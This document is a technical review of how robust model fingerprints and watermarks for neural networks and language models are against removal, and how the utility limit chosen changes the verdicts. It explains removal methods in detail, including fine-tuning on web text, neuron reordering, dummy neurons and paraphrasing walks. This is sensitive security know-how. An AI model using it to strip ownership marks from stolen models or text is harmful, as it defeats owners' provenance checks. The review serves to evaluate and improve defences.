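Papers that introduce a fingerprint often measure a model's utility carefully after the owner adds the fingerprint, but hardly at all after a thief modifies the model. Sun and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on how a model structures the conclusions of its answers on one subject. They assume that the thief preserves utility "as much as possible", which doesn't limit how much utility the thief can lose. Their utility tests compare a model before and after the owner adds the fingerprint, using samples of 100 questions from six benchmarks.

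Those samples are small even for that purpose. At around 50% accuracy, chance shifts a score on 100 questions by about five points. The model with a fingerprint for mathematics questions improved from 48% to 58% on one science benchmark, and by almost five points on average over the six tests. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, but with this much noise, a loss of several points on any one benchmark could also go unnoticed.

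The fingerprint survived all 57 combinations of model and test condition, so the missing limit matters only for the rival schemes. Instructional Fingerprinting failed on all three models after either of two pruning methods removed half of the weights, but the results table omits the pruned models' accuracy. If pruning had made the models useless, an owner could learn little from those failures about the risk of theft.

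*Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also assumes "utility-preserving modifications" but gives no number for how much utility must remain. Its fingerprint mixes words from several less widely used languages. Adding the fingerprint lowered average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 72.5% to 72.3%. For the attacks, the main table reports only how many fingerprints survived.

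On a model with nine billion parameters, 68% of the fingerprints still worked after 30% pruning, but only 17% did after 40%. Cui and colleagues treat the drop at 40% as a limitation of all the schemes they tested. This may judge the fingerprints too harshly, because the researchers pruned the model in one step without repairing it afterwards, which may have badly damaged the model itself.

Two papers from October 2026 give more attention to what the thief loses by trying to remove the fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* tests a thief who knows the whole verification method and trains the model to evade it while trying to preserve ordinary performance. Stronger attacks did more damage to the model, but its similarity to the source model stayed above the owner's threshold throughout. On one model, doubling the weight given to evasion barely reduced the similarity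 but made performance much worse. This attack therefore failed regardless of how useful the stolen model had to remain.

The result is less clear in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for identifying related models by comparing patterns in their weights. A targeted change to the weights reduced the similarity score to 0.65 and raised perplexity by 12.41%. A second attack, chosen to limit the loss of utility, reduced the score to 0.89 and raised perplexity by 3.08%. The paper concludes that weakening the fingerprint further generally reduces utility more.

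Elsewhere, the same paper uses 0.9 as a working threshold for deciding that two models are related. If that threshold applies here, the weaker attack narrowly succeeds, and the thief has no reason to use the stronger one. A 3% rise in perplexity doesn't show whether the model would be noticeably worse at any particular task.

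## Proofs that removal must cost quality, and what they assume

An experiment can show that one attack failed, while a proof can cover every possible attack. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* explains why checking individual surrogates can't rule out removal. Removability is a question of the form "is there a surrogate that, for every input, behaves like the original?", and checking one surrogate answers it only for that surrogate. For weights of limited precision, the paper conjectures that this problem is as hard as any question of that form.

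A proof must define mathematically what counts as a useful surrogate. One definition requires the right answer on every input, while another accepts a program that is right on only a small fraction of inputs.

### Programs that must do exactly the same thing

Theorists first wrote such definitions for ordinary programs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of work from 2001, requires a marked program to compute the same function as the original. Most programs must carry no mark, and no efficient attacker may be able to produce an unmarked program that gives the original's answer on every input. This definition allows the attacker no loss of utility, which favours the owner, since one changed answer disqualifies an attack.

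Even so, Barak and colleagues prove that no watermark meets the definition. They construct programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any working version, but not from queries alone. An attacker who has a marked version of such a program can rebuild the original, which has no mark.

Those programs are contrived, so a watermark might still protect more ordinary ones. Barak and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement until each attacker need only fail now and then on some program. This is also impossible if a strong kind of obfuscation exists. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it is hard to understand but does the same thing. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* also guarantees that if two programs of equal length compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. The argument has three steps:

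1. The attacker obfuscates the marked program. The result still computes the original function, so it is as useful as before.
2. Suppose someone also obfuscated the unmarked original, padded to the same length. The owner's check would almost never find a mark in that result.
3. If the check did find the mark in the attacker's version, it would tell the two obfuscated programs apart, which the obfuscator makes impossible. The mark must therefore be gone.

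Step 3 works only if the marked program and the original compute exactly the same function. The impossibility therefore depends on forbidding the owner to change even one answer. If the owner may change a few, the obfuscator's guarantee no longer covers the two programs, and the proof fails. Barak and colleagues suggest that obfuscation could then help the owner, who could change the program's answer to one random input and use the obfuscator to hide the change.

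### A few correct answers are enough

Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015), in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, proved that watermarking is possible for some programs if marking them may introduce errors too rare for a user to notice. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Their main example is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. No efficient attacker can produce an unmarked program that computes the function correctly on even a small fraction of inputs.

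Such a loose limit suits a pseudorandom function because nobody can guess its outputs, so even a few correct ones have some value. It wouldn't suit a classifier, because even an untrained network matches some of the source model's answers by chance.

Another disadvantage of neural networks is that classifiers compute functions that a network can learn from examples. Barak and colleagues point out that if an attacker can learn a function exactly by sending queries, the attacker can easily remove its watermark by writing a new program from scratch. Model extraction, an approximate version of this attack, therefore often works on classifiers. Liu and Zhandry (2024), in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, observe that provably secure watermarks still seem limited to cryptographic programs, such as those that sign or decrypt messages.

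### A secret change to the last layer

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof for language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Each score includes a bias, a number specific to the token that doesn't depend on the preceding text. To watermark the model, the owner adds to each bias a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The list of these random numbers is the secret key.

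The marked model uses tokens with positive numbers a little more often than it otherwise would. To check a text, the owner looks up the secret number of each distinct token and adds them up. In unmarked text the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel, while in marked text the sum grows with the number of distinct tokens. If the owner has the suspect model's weights, they can run a stronger test by subtracting the original biases from the suspect ones and measuring how well the difference matches the key.

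Christ and colleagues define removal as a game. Unlike the first security game of Lukas and colleagues, it includes a utility condition:

1. A challenger draws a secret key, picks an original model and marks it.
2. The attacker receives the marked model and returns an altered one.
3. The attacker wins if the check finds no mark and the altered model's loss of quality is at most ℓ.

The watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. The loss is measured against the unmarked original, which the attacker never sees.

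### Why a blind attacker fails

Christ and colleagues limit what the attacker knows about high-quality text, to exclude one who could simply train an equally good model. They treat the original model as the standard of ideal text and assume that the attacker can only guess at its biases from the marked ones. The attacker knows that the owner typically changed each bias by about ε, but considers an increase and a decrease equally likely.

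The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the n tokens. Let v be the step from the marked biases back to the original ones, and u the change that the attacker makes. The owner's score, when calculated from the weights, is

score = |v|² − u·v.

Before any attack, the score is |v|², which is close to ε²n. To lower it, the attacker needs a large u·v, which means moving in the direction of v. But the attacker doesn't know that direction, so to the attacker u·v is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation ε|u|.

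Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and ε is 0.5. The score starts at about 12,500, and the owner's change has a length of about 112. An attacker who knew v could halve the score with a change of length 56. A blind change of length 112 would typically move the score by only about 56, and would be as likely to raise the score as to lower it. A typical blind change would need a length of about 12,500, or 112 times that of the owner's change, to move the score by half.

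The theorem sets the limit ℓ at εn/√(log n), which is somewhat below that figure because the limit must also rule out lucky guesses. Ignoring constant factors, the attacker can still move the biases roughly 60 times as far as the owner did without removing the watermark.

Extending the result from weights to text requires further assumptions. The text must contain enough distinct tokens, and for a fixed share of them the model must have had several about equally likely options. The attacker must be limited to altering the biases in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue that an attacker who succeeded by altering other weights could use the result to learn how to alter the biases, but they leave the formal proof to future work.

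This theorem measures quality by the distance between two lists of biases, an imperfect proxy for how well a model writes. Adding the same large number to every bias changes none of the model's probabilities, but it counts as a large loss of quality by this measure. Christ and colleagues handle that case by assuming that the attacker would make an equivalent smaller change instead. More worryingly, a model far from the original may write just as well. The proof shows that a blind attacker has to change the biases a lot, but only experiments can show whether that makes the text worse.

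### The OPT experiments

Christ and colleagues tested the watermark on two open-weight models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. The models wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens, and another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, graded each response out of 100. Unmarked text averaged 59.9. When ε was 0.5 or more, the check detected at least 80% of marked responses.

The attack added random noise to the biases of the larger model. When the noise was as strong as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. At twice the watermark's strength and ε of 1, quality fell to zero, but the check still detected the watermark in at least half of the responses. Noise at five times the watermark's strength defeated the check, but quality was close to zero for any ε of 0.6 or more. The model repeated itself so much that most responses had too few distinct tokens to test.

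Christ and colleagues conclude that the attacker had to lower quality to 0 out of 100 to bring detection down to 50%. A removal like that fails under any utility limit. But random noise is a weak test, because the theorem already covers blind changes of this kind. The test shows that large blind changes ruin the text, which the proof assumed, but it shows little about an attacker who has some idea of which way to change the model.

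The theorem's guarantee is also weak for texts this short. Christ and colleagues bound the chance of missing a watermark by exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε at 0.3 and 100 distinct tokens, the check could miss up to 44% of marked texts. The vast majority of the responses had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

### An attacker who can judge quality

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about watermarks in generated text. It calls a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can erase it without significantly lowering quality, and proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge how good a response is. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that each have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, repeated enough times,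 can turn any good response into any other good response.

Zhang and colleagues score the quality of a response to a prompt from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the new text has no detectable watermark and scores at least as high as the watermarked original. The definition could allow a small quality loss γ, but they set it to zero for simplicity. The new text doesn't have to keep the original's meaning, so if the prompt asked for an essay, a different essay that would get the same grade is good enough.

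The proof models the attack as a random walk among good responses. The attacker makes a series of small changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the text depends very little on where the walk began. The steps don't depend on the secret key either, so the owner's check flags the final text no more often than it flags unrelated text. If the check has a false-alarm rate of 10%, the basic theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 45%, and an extended version gives a rate arbitrarily close to 90%.

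In their tests on news articles continued by Llama-2-7B, the attack lowered the average detection scores of three text watermarks from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. A detection threshold of about 1.645 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. When GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack, it slightly favored the originals, with average verdicts between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. This may understate the damage, because slight preferences counted as zero and the average covered only successful attacks. The model that made the changes was much weaker than Llama-2. When that model wrote the articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text in all 40 cases.

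| Proof | A result is useful if | Can an attacker remove the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | it gives the original's answer on every input | Yes, given strong obfuscation |
| Cohen and colleagues | it is right on a small fraction of inputs | No, for pseudorandom functions, given strong obfuscation |
| Christ and colleagues | its biases are within a set distance of the original's | No, if the attacker doesn't know which way the biases moved |
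| Zhang and colleagues | it scores at least as high as the marked text | Yes, given a judge of quality and small changes that preserve it |

The two proofs that removal is possible allow the attacker no loss of quality, while the two proofs that it is impossible allow a large loss. Each side has therefore chosen the condition that makes its own claim harder to prove, which is the cautious choice for an attack or defence paper. Changing the utility limit wouldn't reconcile Christ and colleagues with Zhang and colleagues.

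The impossibility result and the proof by Christ and colleagues differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In the game of Christ and colleagues, a perfect judge of quality would tell the attacker how far a set of biases is from the original. The attacker could then work out the original exactly from its distances to n + 1 well-chosen points, so the assumption of ignorance would no longer hold. Christ and colleagues cite the impossibility result as a reason their proof has to limit what the attacker knows.

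An attacker who removes the watermark from the weights has to do it only once, and every answer after that has no watermark. The random walk removes the watermark from a single text, so a thief who runs a service would have to repeat it for every answer. The delay and cost would make the service less useful even if each text were as good as before.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), a direct reply, questions whether either assumption holds in practice. It is hard for the attacker to know how many steps of the walk are enough. It is also unclear whether the marked model can judge its own text well enough, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested it could. These objections concern how much work the attack takes and how reliable it is, and they do not refute the theorem.

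The proof in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models* (2026) covers attackers who substitute a limited number of symbols in the marked text, and it doesn't require any judgment of quality. Zhang and colleagues would call this a weak watermark, because the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who replaces most of an essay with something equally good.

### Ordinary web text is enough

The proof by Christ and colleagues assumes that the attacker can learn what good text looks like only from the marked model. But anyone can download ordinary text, and in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested what happens when someone trains a marked model on it. They marked Llama-2-7B in several ways. One was the method of Christ and colleagues, with ε set to 0.6. Another was *GaussMark* (2025), which adds random noise to existing model weights. A third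 was to train the model to imitate a text watermark that favours a secret set of tokens.

They then altered the models in ways that ordinary users do. Quantisation stores the weights with less precision, and merging blends the weights of two models. The table gives the share of 200-token texts that the check detected, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The perplexity column is for the watermark of Christ and colleagues, and lower perplexity is better.

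| Change to the marked model | Christ and colleagues | Perplexity | GaussMark | Imitated text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 7.5 | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantisation (NF4) | 99% | 8.6 | 97% | 98% |
| Merged halfway to the unmarked model | 93% | 7.5 | 68% | 50% |
| Merged 70% of the way | 83% | 6.7 | 33% | 17% |
| 500 steps of full training on web text | 24% | 7.1 | 48% | 35% |
| 2,500 steps of full training on web text | 23% | 7.0 | 29% | 22% |
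| 2,500 steps of full training on mathematics | 51% | 5.9 | 66% | 55% |

Quantisation barely affected any of the three, as expected, because it is designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible. Training on web text had a much larger effect. It took 500 steps and about 8 million tokens, far too few to train a language model from scratch, but detection fell from 98% to 24% and perplexity improved slightly. In the OPT experiments, a blind attacker had to destroy the model to reduce detection to 50%.

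This attack breaks two of the theorem's assumptions, so it doesn't refute the theorem. First, the attacker is no longer blind, because ordinary text contains information about how often each token should appear. Second, full training changes weights outside the last layer. A lighter form of training that never touched the marked biases still reduced detection to 62% after 2,500 steps, so the other weights can evidently learn to counteract the watermark. The argument that an attack on other weights adds nothing new therefore gives little protection here, since the attacker doesn't need to convert it into an attack on the biases.

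The assumption also has an even simpler problem. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer, so an owner who wants to use this watermark has to add them. An attacker who knows that the original had none can disable them and recover the unmarked model with no loss of quality. *OpenMarkX* (2025) makes the same objection.

Perplexity on news articles is a poor guide to a model's other abilities, though, and the comparison includes no benchmarks of them.

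The owner may still be able to identify the model at a 24% detection rate. The check would flag about 24 out of 100 of its texts, compared with about five out of 100 from an unmarked model. As with the domain-specific watermarks, an owner could combine the evidence from many answers, provided the false-alarm rate was measured with the same secret key. The watermark has failed at recognising individual texts, which is what Gloaguen and colleagues want it to do, but it may well still work for proving ownership of a model that answers unlimited queries.

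The results for mathematics overstate how well the watermarks survive, because the check used news texts. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the same kind of model on mathematical answers, none of the watermarks survived. A thief who trains a stolen model for one subject will probably use it for that subject, where the watermark is weakest.

Merging again raises the question of the next-best alternative, because these tests merged the marked model with the unmarked original, and a thief who had the original would have no watermark to remove. Gloaguen and colleagues chose this merge as a harsh test. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), which presents a watermark designed to survive merging, also tried merges with several fine-tuned models and repeated merges. It found that merging with the unmarked model is a good stand-in for the worst case. Surviving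 that merge is therefore strong evidence that a watermark is durable against merging, but a real thief might still fail to remove a watermark that doesn't survive it.

### Newer watermarks and a different kind of bound

Watermarks built into a model's existing weights leave no extra layer to disable. *GaussMark* proves that its false-alarm rate is valid under almost no assumptions, and that its check will detect the mark under certain assumptions about the model. Both guarantees cover the marked model as released, so the fall to 29% after training does not contradict them. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds the watermark into the last layer's weights and reports better resistance to fine-tuning than earlier methods, but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work.

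Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, provide some of the missing theory for watermarks of this type. They describe any modification by how it shifts the model's scores for the next token, and derive an exact lower bound on the average watermark evidence that remains when those shifts meet a mathematical constraint. They also tested a related prediction on two models after a light form of fine-tuning. The prediction tracked the average change in the evidence, and its error stayed within the proven bound at all 160,000 points they checked.

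These bounds relate the surviving evidence of the watermark to the change in the model's scores. They need no assumption about what the attacker knows about good text, but they also include no utility condition, and a large change in scores can make a model better or worse. Proving that removal must reduce quality would also require showing that every change large enough to hide the watermark makes the model less useful.

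## When moving the limit changes the verdict

If a study lists a model's accuracy before and after each attack, anyone can judge the removal again at a different utility limit without repeating the experiment. The table below does this for 13 published results, using limits of one, two, five and ten points and the 90% relative limit. The verdicts are this report's calculations from the published figures, not the studies' own findings. In each row, the attack pushed the watermark below the study's decision threshold, so the verdict depends only on the accuracy lost between the source model and the final surrogate.

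| Removal | Accuracy before | Points lost | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 test, CIFAR-10, all eleven schemes | about 94% | under 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2021 test, ImageNet, the other ten schemes | about 75% | up to 2 | unclear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2021 test, ImageNet, entangled | about 75% | 3 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
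| *Class-feature Watermark*, CIFAR-10, entangled, copied and then attacked | 92.0% | 3.5 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *Neural Dehydration*, CIFAR-10, Frontier Stitching | 93.0% | 4.9 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *Neural Dehydration*, CIFAR-10, Mark | 94.0% | 5.5 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| *Neural Dehydration*, CIFAR-10, Adi | 93.9% | 7.9 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hyperdimensional AdaptHD, pruning | 91.4% | 8.2 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
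| Hyperdimensional Vanilla, noise | 81.3% | 8.8 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| *Neural Dehydration*, CIFAR-10, exponential weighting, pictures from elsewhere | 92.9% | 9.4 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| *Neural Dehydration*, MNIST, Unrelated, no pictures | 98.9% | 9.6 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| *DAWN*, CIFAR-10, copied twice | 94.7% | 9.8 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Hyperdimensional OnlineHD, pruning | 91.8% | 16.4 | no | no | no | no | no |

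In the 2021 test by Lukas and colleagues, all eleven schemes fail on both datasets under the five-point limit, but the entangled watermark would have survived on ImageNet under a two-point limit. It is unclear whether the other ten would have survived on ImageNet under a one-point limit, because the published text gives their losses only as at most two points.

Seven of the 13 verdicts change when the limit moves from five to ten points. That share would be lower in a random sample of removals, because the table leaves out the many attacks in *Neural Dehydration* that lowered accuracy by less than two points.

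The 90% limit is stricter than the ten-point limit, because a tenth of a model's accuracy can't be more than ten points. Three removals pass the ten-point limit but fail the 90% limit. Under the 90% limit, a model can also fail after losing fewer points than one that passes. The MNIST model lost 9.6 points and passes because it started at 98.9%, while the Vanilla model lost 8.8 and fails because it started at 81.3%.

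*ChainMarks* is missing from the table because it gives no accuracy for individual attacks.

### What re-scoring leaves out

A different limit could also have changed the settings that the owner and the thief chose in the 2021 test. Suppose that a scheme has two settings, X and Y, and that these are the best successful attacks on each:

| Setting | Source model | Surrogate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
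| X | 74.0% | 72.5% | 1.5 |
| Y | 75.5% | 73.0% | 2.5 |

With a five-point limit, the owner picks X because 72.5% is worse for the thief than 73.0%, and the study reports a loss of 1.5 points. That result still counts as a removal under a two-point limit. But if the owner had known the limit was two points, they would have picked Y, where no attack stays within the limit, and the scheme would have been robust.

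The "yes" entries for the 2021 test are therefore provisional at one and two points. The effect is probably small, because embedding barely lowered accuracy for most schemes. The "no" for the entangled watermark at two points is firmer. At the setting the owner chose, every successful attack lowered accuracy by at least three points, so the owner could keep that setting and no attack would count.

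Chance is a more serious problem for the entangled watermark, since its loss is only one point above the two-point limit. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights gives slightly different accuracies. A removal test can involve training the source model, the watermark and the attack, and the combined variation may well exceed a point. *HDMark*, the November 2026 study of hyperdimensional classifiers, repeated every configuration with five training runs and ten secret keys for each. A verdict at a one-point or two-point limit needs similar repetition.

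The table also includes only successful removals. A looser limit would allow harsher attacks, which might remove some watermarks that survived the published ones.

### Removal at no cost

For some attacks the utility limit makes no difference because the model loses no utility. *And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) studies white-box watermarks, which the owner reads from a model's weights or internal activity. Many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary as long as the next layer uses the same order. Doubling a neuron's output also changes nothing if the next layer halves the weights it applies to that output. An attacker can therefore remove a watermark that depends on the order, size or sign of particular weights without changing any of the model's answers.

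Yan and colleagues combined changes of order, size and sign, and proved that the combination leaves the model's output unchanged for every input. The attack needs no training data, and the thief doesn't have to know which scheme the owner used or whether there is a watermark. They tested it on nine schemes. An error rate near 50% means the watermark can no longer be read, because guessing would do as well.

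| Scheme | Model's task | Performance before and after | Wrong bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | CIFAR-10 pictures | 91.55% | 50.6% |
| RIGA | Photographs of faces | 95.90% | 49.8% |
| Greedy Residuals | Caltech objects in 256 classes | 55.05% | 52.3% |
| Lottery Verification | CIFAR-100 pictures | 66.40% | 48.4% |
| DeepSigns | CIFAR-10 pictures | 89.94% | 50.6% |
| DeepIPR | CIFAR-100 pictures | 67.94% | 52.2% |
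| Passport-aware normalisation | CIFAR-100 pictures | 74.78% | 51.7% |
| IPR-GAN | Generating pictures of birds | 54.33 (FID) | 52.5% |
| IPR-IC | Writing captions for pictures | 72.06 (BLEU-1) | 51.3% |

All nine watermarks were fully readable before the attack. The last two models aren't classifiers, so they aren't scored by accuracy. FID compares generated pictures with real ones, and BLEU-1 compares the words of a caption with those of a human caption. A limit in points of accuracy can't be applied to either score, but a removal that leaves the score unchanged passes any limit.

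DeepIPR and passport-aware normalisation give the owner a second way to prove ownership. The owner keeps a "passport", a set of secret inputs that determines part of the network, and the model should work well with it. After the attack, accuracy with the passport fell from 67.89% to 0.30% for DeepIPR and from 72.74% to 1% for passport-aware normalisation. The thief's customers, who use the model without the passport, would notice no difference.

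These results contradict part of the 2021 test, in which DeepSigns was the only scheme that reordering neurons could defeat. Yan and colleagues found that reordering alone gave an error rate of 54% for Uchida and colleagues' scheme, and they criticise the earlier study for treating that scheme as immune. The scheme averages the filters in a layer, so their order doesn't matter. But each filter has a separate part for every neuron in the previous layer, and the average depends on the order of those parts.

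*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* goes further by changing the network's shape. The attack adds dummy neurons, which by definition leave the output the same for every input, either because they have no effect or because their effects cancel out. The paper measures how much utility an attack loses and how much training compute, access to data and knowledge of the watermark it needs. Its own attack loses no utility and needs none of the other three. After the attack, nine published watermarking schemes again did no better than chance.

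These attacks meet even a utility limit of zero, the strictest condition in the theoretical work.

### Undoing the changes before the check

An owner can still defeat these attacks by changing the ownership check. Since the thief has only rearranged the model, the owner can try to put it back in order before reading the watermark. Yan and colleagues suggest sorting the weights during embedding so that the owner can later restore their order. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks* tested a way to delete dummy neurons but recovered the watermark only when the owner still had the original marked model.

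Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, present a more general method, called CANON. It relies on the fact that dummy neurons must cancel out everywhere their signals go, or the model's answers would change. The method works in four steps:

1. The owner feeds a set of test inputs through the suspect model and records how each neuron responds.
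2. Neurons that respond to the same inputs, in constant proportion to one another, form a group.
3. The owner adds up the group's effect on every later layer that uses its signals. If the total is close to zero everywhere, the owner deletes the group. Otherwise the owner merges it into one neuron.
4. The owner adjusts all the later layers to fit the smaller network.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on nine white-box schemes and four network designs, with several kinds of dummy neuron combined. They report that it recovered the watermark every time with no loss of accuracy.

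Their test for recovery is not always the ownership test, though. If the original model is available, they check whether the recovered weights match it, allowing for order and scale. Otherwise, or if that check fails, they compare three watermark scores: *c* for the original model, *a* after the attack and *r* after the repair. The repair passes if

*r* − *a* ≥ λ(*c* − *a*) − δ,

where λ is the share of the lost score that the repair must win back and δ is a small tolerance. For example, suppose the attack lowered the score from 100% to 50%. With λ at 0.8 and no tolerance, the repaired model would need 90%. A scheme's decision threshold could be higher or lower than that.

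The experiments also use only MNIST. Jiang and colleagues argue that the data matter little because the method works on the structure of the network. But the method doesn't carry its corrections across attention layers, which are central to most language models, so the result doesn't yet extend to them.

For the networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, the verdict changes from "removed" to "not removed" while the stolen model stays the same. The utility limit does not cause this change, but it could matter again if the thief added a modification that did reduce accuracy. Yan and colleagues point out that a thief can combine their attack with fine-tuning or pruning, which makes the original arrangement harder to recover.

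### Watermarks that fail only after a large loss

*HDMark* is close to the other extreme. The owner adds a 64-bit identity to the class vectors, and the check requires at least 45 of those bits to match, which would happen with an unrelated key less than once in a thousand tries. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data never defeated the check. Pruning defeated it, but only with the large losses shown in the first table.

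AdaptHD's loss of 8.2 points stays within the 90% rule because it is less than a tenth of any starting accuracy above 82%. Before pruning, the AdaptHD models averaged 91.4% over four datasets, with a low of 84.0%. After pruning, they averaged about 83.2%, above the 82.2% the rule requires, so the removal counts as a success. OnlineHD started at 91.8% and kept only 82% of that accuracy, so its removal fails.

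*HDMark* concludes that, with one exception, removal attacks succeed only when they lower the model's performance by more than eight points. It describes the watermark as robust for as long as the model remains useful but gives no figure for "useful".

Quantisation is the exception. The Vanilla model, which learns in a single pass over the data, kept its accuracy when each number was stored in only two bits, but the check recovered 67.6% of the message, below the 70.3% required. This removal would count as a success under almost any limit. The owner can prevent it by embedding a stronger mark, which changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points and brought successful checks back to at least 97%.

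As with ordinary neural networks, a thief can also reorder the numbers in all the vectors and flip some of their signs without changing any predictions. This attack makes the unmodified check fail every time. To undo it, the owner feeds test inputs through both the original encoder and the suspect one and matches up their outputs. The check then succeeded in 100% of trials for OnlineHD, 95% for Vanilla and 79% for AdaptHD. When the thief had also fine-tuned the model, the rates were 100%, 90% and 72%.

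Pruning lowers the performance of a stolen AdaptHD model by 8.2 points, but reordering would let about one thief in five escape with no loss. A thief would naturally try reordering first. Because the 8.2 points measure only how well the watermark resists pruning, applying a utility limit to that figure alone would make AdaptHD look safer than it is.

The figure also depends on the decision threshold. If the owner accepted a 1% chance of a false match, the check would need only 42 bits, and the thief would have to prune more heavily. If the owner wanted that chance to be below one in a million, the check would need 51 bits, and lighter pruning would defeat it. The crossing points are averages over many models. In the reordering test, AdaptHD models passed the check 79% of the time with 74.3% of the bits recovered on average, so some models probably still pass when the average is just below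 the threshold.

### Watermarks in text, judged at three levels of quality

In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) explicitly vary the quality requirement. They study watermarks in generated text rather than in a model's weights, so the attacker alters a passage, and utility means the quality of that passage. They tested five attacks on six watermarks, using three language models of seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of prompts. Prometheus, a language model trained to assess other models' output, graded the resulting 26,096 altered texts from 1 to 5.

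Li and colleagues measure attacks in two ways:

- removal rate = texts that the check detected before the attack but not after it, divided by all texts that it detected before the attack;
- joint success at grade *u* = texts that the check detected before the attack but not after it and that have a grade of at least *u*, divided by all completed texts.

They set *u* at 2, 3 and 4, with 3 as the standard level. Joint success has to be measured text by text, because two separate averages don't show how many texts meet both conditions. If 80% of the texts lose the watermark and 80% are good enough, anywhere from 60% to 80% could meet both.

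The next table gives averages for the prompts from C4, a large collection of web text, calculated from the published results for each watermark and model.

| Attack | Removal rate | Joint success at grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SIRA, which rewrites suspicious passages | 90.3% | 50.8% |
| LLMP, in which a language model rewords the whole text | 86.9% | 69.3% |
| SA, which replaces individual words | 84.8% | 28.7% |
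| DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing | 81.5% | 58.8% |
| RW, a random walk through small changes | 78.6% | 36.1% |

SIRA ranks first on removal alone, but when quality also counts, LLMP ranks first and SA falls from third to last. On SynthID, one of the six watermarks, SA removed the mark from 186 of 191 detectable texts by two of the models, but only 49 of those 186 texts had a grade of 3 or better. Li and colleagues limited the random walk, which is the attack from *Watermarks in the Sand*, to 200 steps, so its low score doesn't conflict with that paper's theorem, which concerns much longer walks.

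LLMP led on average at all three grades. The table below shows its lead over the best other attack, in percentage points, on C4 for the two models on which all five attacks ran against every watermark.

| Watermark | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Unigram | 8.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| SIR | 6.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| UW | 0.5 | 6.0 | 16.5 |
| DIP | 9.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
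| SynthID | 12.1 | 16.7 | 24.5 |

Adding a quality condition therefore changed the ranking, but tightening it only widened the leading attack's margin. At grade 2, that attack leads on UW by about one text in 200, so an even looser condition might have put another attack ahead.

Some individual results differ from the averages. On SynthID text from the Qwen model, raising the requirement from grade 3 to grade 4 changed the leader. SIRA led at grades 2 and 3, with 87% against 85% at grade 3, but LLMP led at grade 4, with 78% against 76%. Other attacks also beat LLMP at grade 3 in three of the remaining 17 combinations of watermark and model on C4.

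The removal rate and joint success are awkward to compare because they have different denominators. The removal rate leaves out texts that the check missed from the start, while joint success counts them as failures for the attacker. LLMP's results on SynthID show how much this difference matters.

| Prompts | Texts | Detected before | Mark removed | Removed with grade 3 or better | Joint success | Share of detected texts |
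|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 200 | 192 | 178 | 170 | 85% | 89% |
| Dolly | 200 | 113 | 112 | 104 | 52% | 92% |

The watermark was harder to detect on Dolly even before the attack, so joint success makes it look much more robust there. As a share of the texts that carried a detectable mark, the attack succeeded slightly more often on Dolly. In an extreme case, the check found almost no SIR watermarks in the Dolly texts before the attacks, so joint success was zero for every attack, and a reader who saw only that zero could mistake it for perfect robustness.

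On C4, however, the change in rank between SIRA and LLMP must come almost entirely from quality. The check detected about 85% of the texts before either attack, so the two denominators are about the same.

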